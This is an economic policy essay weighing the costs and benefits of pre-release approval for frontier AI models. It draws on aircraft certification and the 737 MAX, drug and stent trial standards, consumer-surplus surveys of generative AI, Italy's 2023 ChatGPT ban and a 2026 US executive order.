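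Castro argues against approval of AI models by citing the five to nine years that aircraft certification takes, which matches the FAA's figure for a new type of aircraft. The agency gives three to five years for a modified version of an existing type. But these periods begin when the aircraft is still mostly drawings. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, first flew it in January 2016 and received the certificate in March 2017. The review therefore lasted at most 14 months after the first flight, and Boeing would have spent much of that time on test flights anyway. Certification can still slow the earlier design work, because engineers have to document everything and avoid features that are hard to certify.

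The FAA employs far too few engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit with this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The agency is supposed to handle the most critical or unfamiliar questions itself. Delegation saves time and gives the work to the people who know the design best, but the company that wants the certificate pays and promotes them.

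### The 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but not all the officials assessing the aircraft learned of the change. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

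In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157, bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months.

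Boeing estimated in January 2020 that its costs from the grounding would total $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion was compensation to airlines and other customers, and most of the rest was the extra cost of slowing and interrupting production. Southwest Airlines said the grounding had reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and American Airlines estimated its pre-tax loss from the grounding at about $540 million. Adding the airlines' losses to Boeing's total would count some of the money twice, because Boeing's compensation covered part of those losses. The 346 deaths come to $4.9 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, which is about a quarter of Boeing's estimate.

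The FAA lost much of its standing abroad. Foreign authorities had largely trusted its certificates, but China and the European Union grounded the MAX before it did, and the Europeans insisted on checking the repaired aircraft themselves. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Later approvals slowed. The first MAX was certified 14 months after its first flight, but a longer version, the MAX 10, first flew in June 2021 and still had no certificate four years later. New technical and manufacturing problems at Boeing explain part of that wait, but one wrongful approval can evidently lead to long delays for later products.

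A few more months of the same review would probably not have caught the fault, because some reviewers were working from an outdated description of the software. They needed accurate information and someone independent to question the assumption about pilots. After the crashes, Boeing made the software compare both sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down.

### Certification, investigation and liability

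Flying on a large airline is very safe. From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no major fatal crashes, although one passenger died in an engine failure in 2018. It is hard to say how much certification contributed to this record, because almost no uncertified airliners carry passengers.

Airlines in different regions fly the same aircraft types under equivalent certificates, yet their accident rates differ several-fold. Training, maintenance and air traffic control must account for much of that gap. The closest comparison for flying without certification is amateur-built aircraft, which Americans may fly without a type certificate. In 2011 these made up about 10% of the country's small private aircraft and had 21% of the fatal accidents. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of certification, since hobbyists build these aircraft and often fly a design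 they have never flown before.

Many certification rules exist because investigators worked out why an earlier aircraft had crashed. The British authorities certified the first jet airliner, the Comet, in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as repeated flights would, until the metal cracked from fatigue. This showed regulators what to test for. They then required much more thorough fatigue tests of new designs, which manufacturers could not skip because they needed certification.

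Investigating accidents also reveals causes that no approval of a design would catch. In 1974 an airliner with nothing wrong with it flew into a mountain near Washington, and the FAA then required airlines to fit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The American investigating board can recommend changes but cannot impose them or punish anyone, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. People therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

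A 1994 law barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft over accidents in planes more than 18 years old. Surprisingly, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once it passed that age. They concluded that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Airline passengers can't protect themselves this way, so the result does not show that liability is useless for large aircraft. But the prospect of enormous losses did not make Boeing careful enough with the MAX.

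### Aircraft, telephones and general-purpose models

An airliner does one job, so engineers can list the ways it might fail. Even if testers had such a list for a general-purpose model, the calculation behind the one-in-a-billion standard would mean little, because it relies on aircraft parts failing more or less at random, at measurable rates. Someone who wants a model to help with a cyberattack will keep trying until they find a request that works, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use may still be easy to produce on purpose.

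Aircraft types, unlike frontier models, stay in production and service for decades. A year of review is a small part of that time, and investigators can learn from the first accidents before most of the flights take place. Learning from accidents was tolerable because they were visible, left wreckage and flight recorders, and killed at most a few hundred people each.

Approval was also easy to enforce for mobile phone networks because they needed radio frequencies that only the FCC could assign. Nobody could run a network in secret or download one from abroad. The same control let the FCC put off a decision for years. If a law allowed refusal only for a few named dangers, an authority could still be slow, but it would find it harder to hold back a model as leverage in a dispute about competition.

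In some respects a model is easier to examine than an aircraft. Every copy is identical, so there is no factory to inspect, and testers can run thousands of trials at once without risking a pilot's life. But both models and aircraft can fail in ways that tests of the software alone would not reveal. The MAX's software did what its designers intended, but they had misjudged what would happen when a sensor failed and a surprised crew had to respond.

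## How strict an approval test should be

An approval authority has to decide how strong the evidence for a product must be. Drug regulators usually want a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With a lower limit, fewer useless drugs would pass, but more drugs that work would fail. A larger trial can reduce both kinds of mistake, but patients then wait longer for the drugs that work.

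The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose that approving a bad product would do harm H, that refusing a good one would lose benefit B, and that p is the probability that the product is good. Approval has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × H is smaller than p × B, which means when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If wrongly approving a model does as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the authority should approve any model that is more than 50% likely to be good. That threshold should rise to 90% if a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and fall to 10% if the reverse is true.

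### Deadly and mild diseases

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the best false-positive rate for trials of drugs against 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Using Bayesian decision analysis, they started from a probability that the drug works, assigned a loss to each possible outcome and chose the trial design with the lowest expected loss. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in a working paper of the same title.

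The harm from a wrong decision is measured as health lost per patient, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug scores 0.07 for every disease, which represents the side effects of medical treatment. Refusing a drug that works scores the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

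The trial has costs of its own. If the drug is useless, the people who receive it suffer its side effects. If it works, every extra participant delays it for everyone else, at an assumed 0.004% of the cost of refusing it altogether. With N patients in the country, n people in each half of the trial and an even chance beforehand that the drug works:

expected cost = ½ × 0.07 × (N × false-positive rate + n) + ½ × severity × N × (false-negative rate + 0.00004 × n)

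The working paper gives these results for five of the diseases:

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | People in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published article gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The customary 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer, the deadliest disease on the list, and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, the mildest. The simple formula justifies approving a pancreatic cancer drug once the chance that it works exceeds 9% (0.07 ÷ 0.78), and a prostate cancer drug once that chance exceeds 58%.

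Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which a conventional trial, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of recognising a useful drug, would be the best choice. That disease has a severity of about 0.02 and some 17,500 patients. Using such a trial implies that a wrongful approval is about three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is hard to defend for a fatal illness.

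The 28% figure is less certain than the direction of the result. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, which assumes that the drug would remove the entire burden. Yet the model's trials are designed to detect a small effect, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients. If a pancreatic cancer drug relieved only a tenth of the burden, the same formula would give a best false-positive rate of about 3.5%, close to current practice. The model also assumes even odds that a drug works. If only one drug in ten worked, the evidence would have to be nine times as strong to justify approval. On the other hand, the FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, so its real standard has been stricter than 2.5%.

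A nonbinding draft guidance document from the FDA covers the use of Bayesian methods as the main basis for judging whether a drug is safe and effective. The first approach it proposes for designing such a trial is still to calibrate it to a false-positive rate. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) reports this with some disappointment.

### How long to test a stent

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied the question through doctors' choices of coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, from 2004 to 2013. Europe and the United States both required stents to be safe, but only the United States required proof that they were effective. According to their summary for the London School of Economics, American approval required a large randomised trial, while bench tests or a small trial with no control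 group were often enough in Europe. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier.

This meant that European doctors were already using some stents while American trials of them were still running. If the trials produced useful information, European use of those stents should have become steadier as results came in. Grennan and Town found that it did, and that average use also rose. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. Uncertainty about the two groups was similar at launch, which counts against the idea that companies had simply chosen to test the least understood stents.

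From these patterns they estimated how much doctors dislike uncertainty and how fast trials reduce it. With European testing alone, a stent was worth $560 less, on average, than the doctor who chose it had expected. Another six months of trials would reduce that shortfall to $429, and a year would reduce it to $348. Going from 24 to 30 extra months would reduce it only from $252 to $221. Each extra month of trials also delays patients' access to new stents and costs the company about $1.6 million.

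Total surplus, which counts both patients and companies, peaks at 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirement, where it is 4–6% higher than with no extra trials. American practice was close to this, with an average lag of 10 months for all stents and 17 for those that release a drug. Peltzman had concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness made consumers worse off, but he studied different products in a different period.

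The best length of extra testing depends a good deal on the model's inputs. Europe learned from American trials without paying for them, and allowing for this reduces the best extra requirement to between 6 and 13 months. If new stents varied half as much in quality, or if doctors learned only a fifth as much from each month of trials, hardly any extra testing would be worthwhile. If doctors learned five times as much, the best length would also fall, to 9–11 months, because they would know enough sooner.

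Learning after release could replace some testing before it. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing about stents from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded how patients fared with each one. If doctors could learn as much from use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would be to require no additional trials, and surplus would rise by up to 18%.

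Because the safety rules were the same in the United States and Europe, the study can't measure the value of safety testing. It also assumes that companies would have invented the same stents under a different rule, which may not be true.

### Firms choose what to submit and when to stop

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and would accept a lower standard. At each stage the firm can apply for approval, run another test whose results both sides can see, or drop the product. Firms with the best products and the best early results apply first, while those with weaker results test again or withdraw.

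The threat of refusal keeps the worst products from reaching the regulator, but it does not deter firms whose products are slightly below standard. Approved products therefore often only just meet the bar. The model predicts that wrongful approvals after a short period of testing are more common among large firms, for which tests are cheap. After a long period, it predicts more among small firms, because a small firm that keeps paying for expensive tests appears confident in its product, and the regulator trusts it, sometimes wrongly. Data on 25 years of FDA drug approvals supported these predictions about wrongful approvals, though only as correlations. A regulator's error rate thus depends partly on who applies, so a rise in wrongful approvals does not prove that the regulator has become more lenient.

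Firms can also give up on products too soon. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for tests and decides when to stop testing, and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. In this model, a higher standard makes approval less likely, so the firm abandons more products.

Suppose 100 products each have an even chance of being good. The regulator approves a product once the evidence makes it 80% likely to be good, and the firm gives up if the chance falls to 20%. Fifty products will be approved and fifty abandoned, since the average chance of being good has to stay at 50%. Ten of the approved products are bad, and ten of the abandoned ones are good. Suppose the regulator then raises its standard to 95%. If firms still gave up at 20%, there would be 40 approvals, two of them bad, and 12 good products would be lost. But if the higher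 standard makes firms give up at 35%, there are only 25 approvals, about one of them bad, and 26 good products are lost. Most of the extra loss comes from firms giving up sooner, which a regulator would miss if it looked only at the applications it refused.

A regulator that decides case by case is tempted to keep asking for more testing, because the firm pays for it. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator does better by committing in advance to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise end up demanding. The firm then keeps testing for longer, and both sides gain.

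In an alternative version of the model, the firm alone decides when to apply and the regulator can only approve or reject. If testing were free and delay harmless, this system would let through too many harmful products, while a standard set in advance would produce no errors. When tests are expensive or delay is harmful, this system often does better than the preset standard, partly because the regulator in the model ignores what the firm gains from approval.

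### When waiting is worthwhile

Henry and Ottaviani assume that nobody can undo an approval. When that is true, there can be a reason to wait even if releasing the product today looks better than never releasing it.

Suppose a new AI model would be worth $2 billion to users over the next two months and $10 billion over the rest of its life. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would cause $60 billion of damage, and nobody can recall it after release. Releasing it now has an expected value of $12 billion − 0.1 × $60 billion, or $6 billion.

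If the authority waits two months and learns nothing, it will still want to release the model, but the expected value will have fallen by $2 billion, to 10 − 6, or $4 billion. If it instead learns for certain whether the flaw exists, it can release the model only if the flaw is absent. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10, or $9 billion, which is $3 billion more than releasing the model now.

Information from a review helps the authority only if it could change the decision. Suppose the review would show that the chance of a flaw is either 5% or 15%. Even at 15%, the expected damage is $9 billion, less than the $10 billion of remaining benefit. The authority would release the model in either case, so it has no reason to delay the release for the review.

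Most tests are imperfect. If the review detects the flaw with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 4 + 5d billion dollars. This is more than the $6 billion from immediate release only if d is above 40%. Waiting for a review that detects half of all flaws is worth $0.5 billion more than immediate release, but that advantage disappears if the review also rejects 6% of safe models.

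If the authority can withdraw a model after release, releasing it immediately can be worth more than even a perfect review. Suppose that two months of public use would reveal the flaw after only $5 billion of damage, and that the authority could then stop all further use. Immediate release would be worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (2 − 5), or $10.5 billion. This holds only if the damage is slow and visible and nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights.

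While it delays approval, an authority learns only what its own tests can show, unless it gets news from countries that released the product earlier, as happened with thalidomide.

### What is different about frontier AI

A drug trial usually measures one main outcome in people with one disease. A general-purpose model has no agreed measure of effectiveness, because it does thousands of jobs and may be better than its predecessor at some and worse at others, so the benefit B in the threshold formula is largely unknown. Amodei's proposal avoids measuring benefit by testing only for dangers, but an authority that refuses a model on those grounds still judges, at least implicitly, that the danger outweighs the model's benefit to its users. The authority also cannot easily apply a lenient standard to urgent uses and a strict one to trivial uses, as Isakov and colleagues would for diseases, because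 one release serves both.

Frontier models also change too fast for long trials. Many would be replaced before the end of a 16-month trial, the length that suited stents. Later changes to a model are hard to test too, because the companies that deploy it are often not the ones that built it, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. These companies may add or remove safeguards but lack the expertise and access to test the result properly. The stent results suggest that when a month of testing reveals little, a longer review does little to help, so how well current tests detect danger matters as much as how long a review lasts.

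Harm to people who don't use a model undermines both ways of measuring the costs. Isakov and colleagues assume that the harm from a wrongful approval grows with the number of patients, but a single user of an AI model could injure millions of people. Grennan and Town infer the value of a stent from the choices of doctors acting for their patients. The victims of a cyberattack do not choose the attacker's model, so demand for the model does not reflect their losses.

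The most difficult problem is that the largest possible losses may account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, a 2% chance of causing $10 billion, a 0.4% chance of causing $100 billion and a 0.08% chance of causing $1 trillion. Each loss is ten times larger than the one before and one-fifth as likely, so they contribute $0.1 billion, $0.2 billion, $0.4 billion and $0.8 billion to the expected loss, or $1.5 billion in total. Adding a 0.016% chance of a $10 trillion loss contributes another $1.6 billion, more than all the others together. The expected loss therefore depends mainly on how extreme a loss the estimate includes, and there is least evidence about the most extreme losses.

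Money values also become hard to interpret at this scale. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a billion deaths would be valued at $14,200 trillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. People could never pay that sum, so it no longer measures their willingness to pay for safety. Averaging suits a company that can offset one failed product against others that succeed, but it gives no special weight to a loss from which nobody could recover, such as the end of civilisation.

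One alternative is to ignore probabilities and guard against the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell warn against a crude version of this approach. They argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule available, and that anyone who imagines it should also consider how people would respond to the danger. Guarding against the worst case can also favor approval, since a refused model might have helped to stop a pandemic.

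Another approach is to calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely a disaster must be without review for the expected harm prevented to equal the cost of the delay. If a review costs $2 billion and would certainly prevent the billion deaths, the break-even probability is about 1 in 7 million. For a smaller disaster, such as a $60 billion cyberattack, it is about 1 in 30. People can debate whether a 1 in 30 chance is realistic using evidence from past attacks and the model's capabilities. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1 in 7 million chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a chance a thousand times smaller.

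## What users lose when an AI model is late

An analyst needs to know the cost of the delay to calculate a break-even probability. Economists have estimated what AI as a whole is worth to American consumers, but they have much less evidence on what each new model adds.

### Paying people to give up AI

Sales are a poor guide to how much consumers value AI because most use free versions. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored valuing digital goods by asking people whether they would give up access for a given payment. Each person gets one randomly chosen offer, and the shares who refuse at different prices form a demand curve.

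In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis reports that at the end of 2024 he and his colleagues asked 2,000 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month.

| Payment offered | Share who would keep AI | Area under the curve since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.8 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.1 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.9 |
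| $20 | 42.1% | $5.8 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.6 |

The last column comes from joining the survey points with straight lines. The areas add up to $98, the average monthly value that Collis reports. Multiplying that by 82.3 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $97 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson compare this surplus with about $7 billion of American revenue from the same kind of tools.

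Half of the $98 comes from the band between $150 and $400, and that half depends on only two survey results. The typical user values AI at far less than $98, since about half would give it up for a month for $3, and 44% would for $1. Raising the offer from $55 to $150 barely changed how many people accepted, which suggests that some were reacting to the idea of losing AI and largely ignored the amount.

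Hausman's telephone shortcut, which estimates surplus from revenue, doesn't work here because it starts from the price people pay, and most AI users pay nothing. To get a surplus of $97 billion from $7 billion of revenue, the price elasticity would have to be about 0.04, meaning that a 10% price rise would drive away only 0.4% of customers.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise in July 2025 and March 2026 with offers of up to $500. Between the two surveys, the average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the number of users from 99 million to 115 million, so the total value rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual total at $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. Growth before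 mid-2025 is harder to trace, because Collis's figure for the end of 2024 is $98, the same as the paper's for July 2025, and the paper also reports a smaller survey from December 2024 with a median of only $0.52.

These totals could easily be too low. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500. If all of them would have required $1,000, the average would be $60 higher. Nobody in the 2025 and 2026 surveys actually lost access or received money, and Collis notes that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offer was real. The totals also leave out users over 64 and the profits of companies whose employees use AI.

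People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the higher figure is right for tools people already have. Users waiting for a new model don't have it yet, so their loss from a delay is better measured by what they would pay to get it sooner. The researchers also asked each person about losing AI while everyone else kept it. A job applicant may value AI partly because it puts her ahead of other applicants, and she would not lose that advantage if a rule delayed the next model for everybody.

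### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much data to train AI. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could estimate its effects by comparing Italians with people elsewhere in Europe.

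Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Compared with programmers in other European countries, Italian programmers produced about 50% less in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Their output then recovered.

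A 50% fall in output is surprisingly large. Even if everyone who relied on ChatGPT stopped work completely, they must have been producing at least half of all output for it to fall that far, and ChatGPT was only four months old. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and finds that after the ban, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. The 50% figure is therefore a weak basis for estimating what users lose when a model is delayed.

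Many Italians got around the ban on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the use of tools such as Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose significantly compared with the level predicted from a weighted mix of other countries. Programmers shared instructions online, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available throughout. Workarounds make the measured effect too small, because researchers can't tell which Italians still had access. If a third of ChatGPT's users kept access, an average fall of 8.7% across all users would mean a fall of about 13% among those who lost it.

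*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that during the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. This is a good comparison because any news about a company would have affected both groups. According to the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, text-detection tools also indicated that the Italian analysts were using AI less. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, especially for companies that few analysts or large investors followed.

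The effect on share prices is harder to interpret. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of the study by the investment firm Mirova, reports that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban. But a company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared restrictions lasting for years, or reacted to something else, so the fall in share prices doesn't measure what companies lost in those four weeks.

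*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports Bertomeu's conclusion that regulators should do a careful cost-benefit analysis before such bans. Bertomeu's study covers only the costs, since share prices and forecasts do not measure what Italians gained in privacy.

Brief outages provide similar evidence. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that small investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages. The drop shows that people were using the tool, but trading less may not have made them worse off. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that customer-service workers who lost their AI assistant during outages still did better than colleagues who had never had one, apparently because they remembered what they had learned from it. Users may therefore lose less from a brief outage than from never getting the AI at all.

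When a model is late, users keep the tools they already have, so unlike in a ban or an outage, they don't have to rearrange their work or look for a way around a block. A closer comparison would be the loss of one leading model while its rivals remain available, as happened when the American government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5.

### From access to output

Even when AI clearly speeds up a task, the final product may not improve as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

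Much of the gap may arise because programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed for a release, a tool that wrote it instantly would raise the number of releases by at most 43%. Downloads may be flat because few people want the extra programs, or because new programs take time to catch on. Companies also don't download software that they write for themselves. Even so, an analyst who valued a new model by the amount of code it produces would greatly exaggerate the loss from a delay.

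Many companies don't use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reported that the share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on Census Bureau surveys. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of those with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

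A firm that has not adopted AI loses nothing today if the newest model is late, but it could lose later if the delay also postpones the model that would have led it to start using AI.

### What the newest model adds

The July 2026 figure implies that American consumers would lose about $46 billion if they had no generative AI for three months. If a single new model were delayed by three months, they would lose only the extra value it would have provided over existing models during that time.

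The surveys allow a rough estimate of that value. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly value per user rose by $26.50, or about $31 billion a year across the 99 million people who already used AI. On an index of many AI tests compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, the median leading model stays at the top for about seven weeks. At that rate, about five models would take the lead in eight months, and each would add roughly $6 billion a year in value for American consumers.

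This method attributes the whole increase to new models, although people also got better at using AI and companies added features. Its results are also unstable. From March to July 2026, developers released several stronger models while the value per user fell slightly, so the same calculation would assign those models no value. A change of a few dollars between surveys of this size could be chance.

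If a review delays only one company's model, many of its customers can turn to a rival's model that they already use. In the survey reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. The median time in the lead is seven weeks, so a company that waits seven weeks for approval has about an even chance of missing its whole period in the lead. That could be very expensive for the company, while most users would lose little.

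Open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier, according to Epoch AI figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A three-month delay that applied only to closed models could therefore shrink their lead to about a month. The same article cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, where open models processed more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending there. So developers were content with cheaper models for much of their work, but would pay a great deal more for a better model on some tasks. Most of the loss from a late model is probably on those tasks.

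Company revenue also gives some evidence of how much value new models add over older ones, but it is easy to misread. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, but most of that money would have gone to older models if the new ones had been late.

OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September 2026 but stalled after the weak debut of GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. At the end of November, annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, which must have been about $62 billion. If the disappointing model explains the whole gap, a successful one would have brought in another $12 billion a year.

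Much of that $12 billion would probably have come from competitors. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the drop partly to users disliking Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. If two-thirds of the $12 billion came from people who were almost as happy with another company's model, only about $4 billion would be new spending.

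New models also make existing work cheaper. Anthropic reported that a model it released in September 2026 completed tasks at 40% lower cost than its predecessor, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). A business that spends $100,000 a year on such tasks would save $40,000, so a three-month delay would cost it $10,000. The loss would be larger if the business would also have used AI for new tasks at the lower price. The saving is a gain to society only if the new model needs less computing power. If the developer instead accepts a smaller profit, the saving only moves money from its shareholders to its customers, and the developer could offer the same discount on the old model during the review.

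To reassure investors about falling prices, Anthropic pointed to a price cut on a model it launched in November 2025. The company's revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% the following quarter. But its coding agent, Claude Code, was growing quickly around the same time, so the price cut probably explains only part of the increase.

### From a model to a patient

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a more serious claim, that holding back AI models could kill people. The article lists faster diagnosis and quicker drug discovery among the benefits at stake. It gives no estimate of how many people would die, and the deaths it attributes to slow drug approval can't supply one. Those estimates concern finished drugs that doctors could have prescribed straight away. Before an AI model can save someone's life through a new drug, several other things have to happen:

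1. Researchers use the model to find a promising molecule that they would otherwise have missed or found later.
2. Chemists make it and test it in cells and animals.
3. A company pays for human trials, which about nine in ten drugs fail.
4. Regulators approve it.
5. The company manufactures it, and insurers or governments agree to pay.
6. Doctors prescribe it to patients who would have done worse on an existing treatment.

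A better model helps most with the first two steps. It might also improve the design of trials, but it can't show in a week whether patients live longer over two years.

How late the drug arrives depends on how the model helps the researchers. Suppose discovery takes four years, and a new model would shorten it by six months if the researchers had it from the start. If they get the model three months late, they have it for 45 of the 48 months and still save a little over five and a half months, so the drug arrives about 11 days late. If the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 30 people die because of the delay.

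But if the model produces the decisive idea on the day researchers first use it, and every later step has to wait for that idea, the drug arrives a full three months late and 250 more people die. The loss could also be zero, if the old model would have found the same molecule or the company had no money for a trial until the following year.

Gieringer's estimates of the lives saved by new drugs suggest an upper limit on the deaths that a delay to AI models could cause by delaying drugs. If every new drug arrived three months late, about 900 to 1,900 more people would die each year. A delay to AI models would cause that many deaths only if every new drug depended on the newest model and arrived the full three months late. His estimates are based on medical progress between 1950 and 1977, so the limit would be higher if AI made drug discovery much faster than it was then.

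Releasing a model that is better at diagnosis sooner could save lives. Anyone can describe their symptoms to a chatbot on the day of its release, though hospitals take longer to benefit because software that reads scans normally needs its own FDA clearance, and the hospital has to buy it and train staff. Suppose 10 million people a month ask a chatbot about something that could be serious, and in 1% of cases the new model correctly urges them to see a doctor when the old one would not have. If one in ten of those people acts on the advice, and one in a hundred of those who act would otherwise have died, the new model saves 100 lives a month.

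These percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of them for a new model compared with its predecessor. Tripling all three would raise the estimate to 2,700 lives saved a month, and cutting each to a third would lower it to about four. An analyst would also have to subtract the cases in which the new model gives worse advice than the old one.

Some people could still use a model during its review. The same article accepts early access for people who defend computer systems against attack, and a rule could also give access to hospitals and drug researchers. That would prevent much of the medical harm from waiting, except for people who rely on public chatbots. Early access would be hardest to allow for models that are very good at biology, because skills that help researchers design a drug may also help someone design a weapon.

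## Approval in practice in the United States and China

In the summer of 2026, American officials interrupted the release of frontier models from two companies, although no law required the companies to get approval. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before public launch, mainly to control the content of chatbots' answers. Neither government publishes enough to show what losses the delays caused or what harms they prevented.

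### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company had kept it from the public. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe a process with four steps:

1. Within 60 days, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
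2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft had 90 days.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, before it goes to the public.

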